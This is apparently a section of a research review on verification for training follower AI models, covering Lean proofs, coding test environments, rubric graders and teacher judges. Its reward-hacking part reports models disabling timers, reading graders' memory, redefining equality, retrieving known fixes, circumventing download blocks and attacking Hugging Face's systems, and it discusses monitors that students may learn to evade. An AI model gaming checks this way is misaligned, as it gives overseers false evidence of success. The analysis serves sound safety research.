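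About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's earlier warning that some results without formal proofs could have issues. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Three withdrawals out of roughly 400 papers without Lean code is a low rate, though errors in long prose proofs can take years to surface.

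The Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main claim, and OpenAI never said it did. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 results doesn't state the main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

The other extreme is the result that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the result's formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. A mathematician can check those nine lines and rely on Lean instead of reading the 199-page paper.

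Lean can also help train graders of prose proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a method that labels a prose proof correct if its Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the steps of the two versions match. A grader trained on these labels then judges prose proofs step by step. This gives developers a source of labels besides experts such as those DeepSeek used, but the labels' accuracy depends on how well the reviewing model compares the two versions.

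### Followers on contest and research proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 soon fell behind the leaders. It scored 61.9 on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, but by March 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 76.7 and Google's Aletheia 91.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best open model on *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a July test of proofs in university mathematics.

| Model | Undergraduate problems | More advanced problems |
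|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (best overall) | 64.5 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (best open model) | 54.0 | 40.0 |
| Average of proprietary models | 55.3 | 35.9 |
| Average of open models | 39.0 | 23.6 |

DeepSeek trailed the leader by about 10 points but beat some well-known American models. GPT-5.2 scored 26.7 on the advanced problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.8.

The gap was much wider on research problems. In October 2026, First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten problems. People had already solved the problems but had not published the solutions. About 30 experts graded the answers double blind, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines Astra with other models, solved nine for $1,888. Humanize, which ran on Moonshot's open model Kimi K3,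 solved none and cost about $2,000. Reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then ten months old.

First Proof deducted points for wrong answers, so a system could score higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a flawed proof. Yet every proof that Humanize submitted contained major errors, which suggests that it was bad at recognizing its own mistakes as well as at solving the problems. Humanize is only one system, and a better one might have achieved more with Kimi K3. The result also doesn't test DeepSeek's training method, since Kimi K3 comes from a different company.

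### Why DeepSeek could build its own grader

This case shows that a follower can build a useful checker without an answer key or a stronger model. The follower still needed experts to set the standard and a starting model that could write some sound proofs and interpret criticism of the others. A leader can use the same method with a better starting model and more computation, so a follower that builds its own checker can stop depending on its teacher and still remain behind the leader.

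The method also depended on errors in proofs being much easier to confirm than to find. An error is at a particular place, so once someone has pointed it out, another reader can check that place. This made the second grader's job easier than the first's, and eventually let the developers use the two graders to label proofs without people.

Contest proofs were easier still to grade because they are short and self-contained. Under DeepSeek's criteria, a proof that cited an outside result without proving it could not get full marks, so the grader had everything it needed in the proof itself. Research papers constantly rely on other papers, so a grader has to know whether the cited result is true and whether it applies. This may partly explain why followers do so much better on olympiad problems than on research.

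Outside mathematics, the method should carry over best to work with faults a reader can point to, such as a legal memo that cites a repealed law. It helps less with an essay that is dull but has no errors, because the first of the two graders has no specific fault to report and the second has nothing to confirm.

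## Software engineering, where tests cover part of the job

Programmers can check much of their work by running it, which takes less effort than grading a proof and needs no expert once the tests exist. But a change to a large program can pass the tests and still be unacceptable to the program's maintainers. A student model in training may also find ways to pass the tests without doing the work.

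### How a repository becomes a training task

Programmers keep a large program in a repository, which holds its files and a record of every change. Someone who finds a bug reports it in an issue. A programmer who fixes the bug submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve Python repositories, according to Epoch AI.

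Developers can turn the same records into training tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an automated pipeline for doing this. The pipeline separates a merged fix from its tests and restores the repository to its state before the fix. It puts the repository in a container, an isolated environment with everything the program needs to run, and confirms that the new tests fail before the fix is applied and pass afterward.

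Suppose a calendar program crashes on February 29. One test opens that date, failing before the fix and passing after it. Other tests open ordinary dates to check that the fix doesn't break anything else. The student gets the bug report and the broken program, and may take a hundred or more steps to read files, run commands and edit code. It earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

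### Making tasks in bulk

*GLM-5* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer Zhipu produced such tasks. It collected pairs of issues and pull requests and used rules and language models to discard unclear ones. Software then determined how to install each repository and run its tests, and a language model wrote the code to interpret the results. The process produced over 10,000 tasks from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. Models also wrote thousands of command-line tasks, each with its own tests.

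During reinforcement learning, the developers left out attempts that failed because the container had crashed, since those said nothing about the model's skill.

Other Chinese developers have worked on a larger scale. Xiaomi trained a model on about 120,000 environments, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team describes making about 800,000 tasks, partly by planting bugs in working programs. They kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass again.

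All of these methods let a student train on problems its teacher can't solve. Human programmers have already written the fixes and many of the tests, and the original code is the fix for a planted bug.

Producing tasks in bulk also lets in defective ones. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that careless automation accepts environments that never run the intended tests. The Qwen team found instructions that referred to private Slack conversations, and tests that required solutions to repeat a spelling mistake from the original fix. OpenAI has found similar flaws in public benchmarks, which arise because programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. When the Qwen team used a model to find and remove bad tasks, their student improved on two of three benchmarks and stayed about level on the third.

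### What passing tests leave out

A program can behave correctly today and still be badly designed. Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, give an example in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). The task was to send every warning in a C++ program through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, so an ordinary test passes. But if a programmer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will reach the file.

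Tests can miss security flaws too. A function that looks up customers by name might insert the user's input directly into a database command. It will pass every test that uses ordinary names, but an attacker who types a fragment of code could read the whole database. It is also hard to test whether code is readable or duplicates code already in the repository.

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how much these omissions matter. Four active maintainers from three of the repositories in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models for 95 tasks, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

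The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, so their decisions were noisy or their standards had changed. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged them than when tests did, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

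Tests have a low accept ratio when the standard is whether a maintainer would merge the change. Suppose 60 of 100 changes pass the tests and maintainers would merge 30 of those 60. If the tests reject nothing that maintainers would merge, they accept all 30 good changes and 30 of the 70 bad ones. That is 100% of the good changes and about 43% of the bad ones, a ratio of about 2.3. A student trained on the passing changes would learn from as many bad ones as good ones.

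METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. On the other hand, the human fixes averaged only about 17 lines, which leaves little room for bad design. An earlier METR study used changes averaging over 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the work.

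#### Extending the check

Developers can write checks that cover more of the job, but these take more labor or rely more on a model's judgment. For FrontierCode, maintainers of 36 repositories wrote criteria for 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grader checks some criteria automatically, for example by running the model's own tests on the original broken program, where they should fail. A language model judges others, such as readability. At 40 hours per task, a set of 10,000 tasks, as large as GLM-5's, would take about 200 person-years.

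For websites, the Qwen team used a method that needed fewer resources. One model plans a series of clicks and form entries, a browser carries them out, and a second model grades recordings of the result. Training a student on the best of four attempts, selected this way, raised its human-evaluation score from 78 to 84. Graders that saw only the code and still images worked less well, because students learned to raise their scores by writing longer code.

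The grader for a long project can also retest earlier work. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a model extends the same program through a series of steps, and most graders recheck what it built before. When the task is to make the program faster, the reward is

reward = correct × fast enough

where each term is 1 or 0. A fast program that gives wrong answers earns nothing. The grader runs on a copy of the files in a separate container, which makes it harder for the model to tamper with.

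### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a check without doing what its designers meant it to measure. A model that reward hacks exploits a flaw in the check, whereas an honest but mistaken fix can pass an incomplete test by accident.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents several cases involving OpenAI's o3. Asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that disabled the timer, searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, and returned it. In another task, o3 redefined the "equals" operation so that any answer would match the correct one. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan in the first case followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

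An easier shortcut is to find the real fix, which may still be in the repository's history or on the public web. Over one weekend, a model in training at the AI company Poolside gained 20 percent on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, reaching about 64 percent, enough to lead the public ranking. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks didn't rise. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, trace the jump to containers that still held the repository's later history.

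In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the attack as an apparent attempt to cheat on the models' assigned tests.

#### How often it happens

| Published | Model and task | Measured rate |
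|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | An early o3, on METR's general software tasks | 0.7% of runs |
| June 2025 | The same model, on one AI research task | Eventually every run |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, on an early version of MirrorCode, a programming test | Attempts in about 80% of runs |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 Max, on SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successes retrieved the known fix |
| June 2026 | Qwen-Turbo after training, on three versions of SWE-bench | Attempts in 38% of runs |

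These rates count things too different to show a trend. METR found reward hacking over 43 times as common on its AI research tasks as on its general ones, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program. The 63 percent figure, from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, counts looking up an answer as reward hacking. Looking up an answer would be sensible for a programmer at work, but it makes the score a poor measure of skill. When Jain's team at the coding company Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell sharply.

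Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often, but agreement that their methods are more sophisticated. Some models that don't hack on standard tasks do hack on harder versions.

This is also a problem for distillation, because a developer that keeps only the teacher's successful attempts will keep the successful hacks too, and the student will copy them. Hacks learned in one setting can also spread to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment designed for studying reward hacking, first by copying filtered examples and then by reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, a different programming test, the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 3 to 38 percent. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3 percent after copying, but reinforcement learning raised it to 17 percent.

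### Why a checker gets worse during training

An accept ratio depends on both the checker and the kinds of bad answers it receives. Training changes those answers, making honest mistakes that fail the tests less likely and hacks that pass them more likely. The same tests therefore accept a growing share of the bad answers.

Suppose the tests accept 95 percent of good answers, 5 percent of honest mistakes and every hack. The table shows what happens as hacks become common.

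| Stage | Good | Honest mistakes | Hacks | Accept ratio | Good share of passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 69% | 1% | 15 | 86% |
| Late | 35% | 35% | 30% | 1.9 | 51% |

The student has improved slightly, but its pass rate has nearly doubled, from 33 to 65 percent. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would think training was going very well.

Students learn to hack tests faster on hard tasks. If seven of eight attempts at a task fail and the eighth passes through a hack, GRPO gives the hack an advantage of +2.65, the same large reward it would give a rare correct solution. To overtake its teacher, the student must learn to solve tasks beyond its current ability, and those are the tasks where the fewest correct solutions compete with hacks for reward.

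*hacktrace* (2026) gives an extreme example. In seven of nine training runs with no countermeasure, the student ended up passing the visible tests on 90 to 100 percent of problems but the full test set on only 1.7 percent. The other two runs collapsed and solved no problems. For a student that passes the visible tests 98.3 percent of the time, those tests have an accept ratio of about 1.02, so passing them is almost no evidence that the program works.

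### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to close the loophole. The Qwen team removed later changes from each repository's history, but as training continued, the student began reconnecting the repository to GitHub, the website that hosts the originals, or downloading it again. Cutting off internet access would have stopped legitimate work such as installing software, so the developers blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a download instruction. On manual inspection, they found that this effectively ended the hacking in that training run.

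The Qwen team also removed the later history in *The Verification Horizon*, but a newer student still retrieved existing solutions in 4.3 percent of its attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall, so training would have favored them.

The team then added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious steps. Every so often, a reviewing model searched recent attempts for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

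| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged behavior | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with flagged behavior | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passing | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total fell while honest success rose by half, which means much of the unmonitored student's apparent skill was false. The main weakness of this evidence is that the same kind of monitor supplied both the penalty and the final count, so a student that had learned to hide its hacks would look honest in the table. METR warns that penalizing detected hacks can teach a student to hide them, and recommends using the monitor to find flaws in the checker and then fixing those flaws.

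Penalties can also visibly fail to stop hacking. *hacktrace* tested a penalty based on a detector that reads the student's internal activity, and at least two runs still ended in hacking. One of them passed the full tests on 35 percent of problems, which is much better than 1.7 percent but only half its pass rate on the visible tests.

Asking a model not to hack does little to stop it. On one task, METR found that o3 planned a hack in 16 of 20 runs. It did so in 16 of 20 when the instructions included "Please do not cheat," 14 of 20 with "Please do not reward hack," and 19 of 20 when METR asked for methods the task's designer probably intended.

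Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach, telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. According to Rogero, Anthropic had found that models that learned to hack also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage safety research, and this instruction reduced those side effects. But the tests still reward hacks, so the instruction doesn't improve the tests' accept ratio.

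### Followers on tested and untested work

Qwen3-Coder-Next can be compared directly with one of its teachers. Before training with its own rewards, it learned partly from the successful coding attempts of Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model six times its size. The student beat this teacher in competitive programming (58.9 to 44.9 on LiveCodeBench) and in editing code in several languages (66.2 to 60.4). It lost on both versions of a full-stack development test, which covers a wider range of programming work, and on two tests of writing database queries. Automatic checks score all of these tasks, so, as with Phi-4, automatic checking didn't guarantee that the student would win. Its wins are also hard to attribute to checking alone, because it had a newer base model and other teachers.

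Comparisons between companies are less exact because outsiders don't know how much each follower learned from any one leader. The table compares Moonshot's Kimi K3 with two leading American models. The Rails scores come from Ruby on Rails (2026), a framework for building websites, and the scores in the next row come from the makers of the programming language Kotlin (2026). Revelo's *Code Index* combines three private sets of coding tasks. The leaderboards on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page include sudo L7, which has 60 tasks about engineering judgment, such as choosing a design or recognizing that technically correct code shouldn't ship.

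| Tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rails | 92 | Not listed | 90 |
| Kotlin | 73.7 | 70.7 | 66.7 |
| Code Index | Not listed | 45.0 | 36.1 |
| sudo L7 | 32.2 | 31.1 | 12.2 |

Kimi K3 got 94 percent of Astra's score on Kotlin, 80 percent on the Code Index and 39 percent on sudo L7. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7 on sudo L7, about half of Astra's score and a third of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 50.6. These results are consistent with followers doing worse where tests cover less of the job. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1 on sudo L7, so weak engineering judgment is not limited to followers.

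Task difficulty could explain part of the pattern. On FrontierCode in June, the best open model, Kimi K2.6, got 71 percent of Opus 4.8's score on the full set, 47 percent on the hardest 100 tasks and 28 percent on the hardest 50. All the tasks were graded the same way, so harder tasks were enough to widen the relative gap. The gap can also vary among tasks graded by tests. In the Qwen team's early 2026 comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 led the best open model by 3 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 13 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

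Another possible explanation is that followers do better on public benchmarks, whose tasks are easier to prepare for. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February because of contamination, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). But preparation for public tasks can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K3 came much closer to Astra on the Code Index, which is private and hard, than on sudo L7.

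People don't always prefer the leading models' work either. In Code Arena, where people compare models' work and vote, GLM-5 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in February. Qwen3.7-Max later ranked fourth, behind only Claude models. A voter can see whether a web page looks good and responds to clicks, but probably won't notice whether another programmer could maintain its code.

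The follower's gap therefore seems to grow when the standard is expert engineering judgment, but there is too little evidence to say how much of that growth comes from missing tests. METR's method could separate the causes because it has maintainers and tests judge the same changes. So far, METR has applied it only to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

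## Rubric-graded professional answers and the teacher as grader

Software tests miss many errors but give consistent results. No such test exists for a doctor's advice or a lawyer's memo, so developers who want to train a model on this kind of work often use a rubric, a list of specific criteria for a good answer, each worth a number of points. A language model, called the judge, checks which criteria the answer meets.

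### From an answer to a score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq.

Suppose one model recommends the full 780 and shows its arithmetic, while another recommends 150 and explains why in two sentences.

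| Criterion | Points | Full dose, with arithmetic | Small first dose, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula (base deficit × weight × 0.3) | +5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | +5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | +4 | No | Yes |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, then adjusts the dose for safety | +3 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | +3 | Yes | No |
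| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | +2 | Yes | No |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk of overcorrection | −1 | Yes | No |

The judge returns a yes or no for each criterion, and a common way to turn these into a reward is

score = points earned / total positive points

The rubric's positive points add up to 22. The safe answer earns 9 of them, or 41 percent, and a strict judge gives the risky answer the same score. A lenient judge that accepts the arithmetic alone for the fourth criterion gives the risky answer 12 points, or 55 percent, so training would favor it.

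### How well model judges agree with physicians

The best-known rubric test in medicine is OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI built it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, each worth −10 to +10 points. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, such as whether the answer clearly tells a user to seek emergency care, apply to many.

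Physicians also graded 29,511 model answers against the consensus criteria. Researchers can test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with the physicians', as *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) did on a sample of 3,000 answers. The usual measure of agreement is macro-F1, on which a perfect match scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5.

On 52 HealthBench cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found that model judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) compared a model judge with clinicians on a different task, choosing the better of two answers to a tricky case. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with the clinicians about which answer was safer was 0.311, and the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.306. The judge agreed with them more on other qualities,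 such as clarity. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1 percent of HealthBench cases have exactly two physician graders, so most disagreements are one against one and it's hard to say who is right.

A model judge is thus almost as reliable as a second doctor, but neither is very reliable on any one criterion. If the judge accepts 70 percent of the criteria an answer meets and 30 percent of those the answer misses, its accept ratio is only 2.3.

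### Training on the score

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether such a noisy score could still train a model. They had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, each based on a reference answer. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers per question, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and GRPO reinforced the higher-scoring ones. On HealthBench, the best student scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's overall rating without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, which may have inflated the gain.

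In a second experiment they trained on part of HealthBench itself and tested on 1,000 other conversations.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

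The reference answers mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote the rubrics. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2, and rubrics from a Qwen model the size of the student led to 31.9. A follower with good expert answers could therefore write useful rubrics without a frontier model.

Copying did badly here, but it can beat training on rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and, separately, on a public set of answers released with them. The model scored 35.1 on HealthBench after copying the answers and 31.9 after training on the rubrics. Copying also scored higher with a larger student.

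In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same student with five different judges and got substantially different scores. Averaging the judges' ratings did no better than using the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and discarding answers on which the judges strongly disagreed worked better.

### Higher scores, worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often training rewards a judge's mistakes, using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, three frontier models checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. On medical questions, all three rejected 39 percent of the weak judge's new credits early in training and 65 percent later. For the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The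 most common error was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, as the lenient judge did with the bicarbonate arithmetic.

A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the frontier models graded with the rubric, they preferred the student trained with the stronger judge over its untrained version on 85.8 percent of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained version on 78.4 percent. They rated the trained student's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90 percent of the rubric points rewarded an answer for including something. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every false or useless thing a model might add.

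*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found an even larger reversal. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever," the trained student wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

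Length was more a symptom than the cause, because cutting the answers by 42 percent didn't restore the lost score. The paper attributes the loss to the weighted sum of criteria, in which reminding a parent to give the baby fluids can earn as much as deciding correctly whether the baby needs a hospital, even though the reminder is far easier to learn. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them, the student recovered a third of the loss. The full method, which also cancels a group's points for specific failures such as delaying urgent care, raised the consensus score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

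Models graded the answers in both studies, so neither shows directly that patients would be worse off. The reversal also depends on the subject, since judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in general dialogue.

Copying a teacher can also raise a student's rubric score by making its answers longer. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained the open model Apertus-70B on answers from GPT-OSS-120B, and its HealthBench score rose from 39.4 to 49.3. After they adjusted for length, the gain was less than half as large, from 35.7 to 40.3. HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, includes a length adjustment in its scoring, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

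Small leads on HealthBench are hard to interpret. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that its Chinese model scored 65.1, ahead of GPT-5.2-High at 63.3. But *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and a Gemini model differed significantly when they graded the same HealthBench answers, so a lead of under two points might not hold with a different grader.

### Borrowing the teacher's judgment

In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) state the usual view of copying, that "the teacher's ceiling directly bounds the student's." They compared three possible teachers for their small medical models and chose the one with the best scores.

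A follower might avoid that limit by having the teacher grade answers instead of writing them. DeepSeek may have tried this. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. In some of them, Claude graded answers against a rubric, which made it act as a reward model for reinforcement learning. The others targeted Claude's reasoning or sought its help rewording politically sensitive answers. Anthropic didn't say how many were for grading.

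When the teacher grades the student's answers, training can reinforce an answer that is better than the teacher's own, as long as the teacher grades it accurately. The student is then limited by how well the teacher grades and by how good an answer the student can occasionally produce.

Suppose a teacher writes an excellent legal memo 20 percent of the time and its student does so 10 percent of the time. If the teacher, acting as judge, accepts 80 percent of the student's excellent memos and 10 percent of the rest, then 47 percent of the accepted memos are excellent, and the student can learn from a better set of memos than the teacher would have written. If the teacher instead accepts 70 percent of the excellent memos and 30 percent of the rest, only 21 percent of the accepted memos are excellent, and the student gains almost nothing over copying the teacher's own memos.

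#### Lambert's reply

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, doubts that the grading mattered much. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he called 150,000 samples "only scratching the surface" and predicted a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next major model. He thought it extremely unlikely that Claude had supplied rewards during a live training run, because the requests came from so many scattered accounts. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he wrote that graders in reinforcement learning are messy and that Chinese labs couldn't afford to use the strongest models as graders.

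The arithmetic mostly supports him. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained its small students for 300 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question, which makes 153,600 answers to grade. Even if DeepSeek had used every exchange for grading, that would have covered about one such run, and only if Claude had judged all the criteria for an answer in a single request.

A follower may not need a closed model as the grader, because the best closed models have little advantage in applying criteria that someone has already written down. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with the majority verdict of their three frontier models, GPT-5 matched it on 92.6 percent of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, matched it on 92.1 percent.

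Instead of paying the teacher throughout training, a developer can buy one batch of verdicts, train its own reward model on them and use that model as often as it likes. Lambert suggests that DeepSeek may have used its samples to start an internal model or run a small experiment. 150,000 verdicts would be a lot for that purpose, more than twice the 60,896 grades physicians gave for HealthBench. The reward model would become outdated as the student's answers changed, so the developer would probably need new verdicts later.

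### Students trained on judgments

In one experiment, a student overtook a teacher whose judgments had trained it. *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a Llama teacher with 8 billion weights and a Llama student with 3 billion. The teacher answered each question many times, and if at least 70 percent of its more confident attempts agreed, that answer became the key. The researchers used this method instead of asking the teacher to grade answers because they considered its direct evaluations unreliable. The student first learned to copy the teacher's solutions that matched the key. The researchers then used the key to label the student's own attempts, trained a reward model on those labeled attempts, and used that model for reinforcement learning.

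| Test | Student after copying | Student after reinforcement learning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.8 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects) | 31.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 |
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems) | 62.9 | 64.2 | 68.2 |

The student narrowly beat its teacher on the first test, tied on the second and lost on the third. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher, the student stayed far behind, scoring 82.6 on GSM8K against the teacher's 93.2. Because the answer key came from a vote, some of the improvement may also have come from averaging out errors, which can let a student pass its teacher without any judge.

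In *Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) used Qwen3-8B to grade a student model's Python solutions to school mathematics problems with a "yes" or "no". They computed the reward from the probabilities the judge assigned to those two words, so each grading took only one token of output.

A student with 125 million weights reached 29.2 percent on GSM8K with the judge alone, close to the 30.5 percent it reached with the true answers. When the judge graded a much larger set of questions without an answer key, the student reached 33.1 percent. A student can therefore learn more from an imperfect judge than from a perfect answer key if the judge lets it practice on many more questions. Training a second student with the judge alone collapsed, but adding rewards from true answers kept it stable. The experiment didn't test whether a student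 could outperform its judge, which was over 60 times the size of the smaller student.

Both experiments used questions with known answers, where judging largely means checking whether the answer is right. They don't settle whether a student can overtake its teacher at giving medical or legal advice.

The closest evidence on open-ended answers comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). The student was Qwen3-4B and the judge was a frozen copy of it, so no stronger model was involved. The judge compared the student's answers in pairs, using 13 general criteria based on HealthBench's rubrics. The researchers introduced a new criterion every 50 steps and gave the newest one half the weight, to keep the student from exploiting any single criterion for long.

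The student's HealthBench score improved by 14.6 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for ordinary rubric training. The judge was the student's own starting version, so the student had learned to write answers that scored higher than its judge's. This is good evidence that a judge's writing ability doesn't have to limit its student's, at least when the criteria come from physicians. But beating a 4-billion-weight judge is much easier than beating Claude, and a HealthBench score can rise while the answers get worse.

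### When the judge's errors become the ceiling

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the grades mostly cancels out over thousands of gradings, so it slows the student's learning without limiting how good the student can become. Bias, like a teacher's systematic errors, doesn't cancel out, and training can amplify it. If an extra paragraph of warnings raises the judge's score for an answer by two points but lowers its true quality by one, the student will learn to add warnings, and its answers will get worse as its reward rises.

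*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect when a student is learning to exploit its training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers. A constant gap between the two judges' scores is harmless, but a growing one suggests exploitation. A follower could reserve its expensive calls to a frontier model for this check, which needs far fewer calls than grading every attempt.

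The judge also limits how far the student can improve when it can't tell a good answer from a better one. GRPO then has nothing to reinforce, even if one of the student's answers is much better than the rest. Comparing answers in pairs can help, but on HealthBench it raised Motwani and colleagues' gain only from 13.4 to 14.6 percent. They suggest that it helps less when criteria are easy to verify, such as whether an answer lists a drug's side effects.

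Splitting the verdict into many narrow criteria helps when the judge makes independent mistakes on each. Suppose a judge is right 70 percent of the time, whether it gives one overall verdict or answers one narrow question. With a single verdict, it accepts 70 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones, an accept ratio of 2.3. Now suppose it checks each answer against nine narrow criteria, and that good answers meet all nine and bad answers meet none. If the judge accepts any answer that it marks as meeting at least five, it will accept 90 percent of good answers and 10 percent of bad ones, a ratio of about 9.

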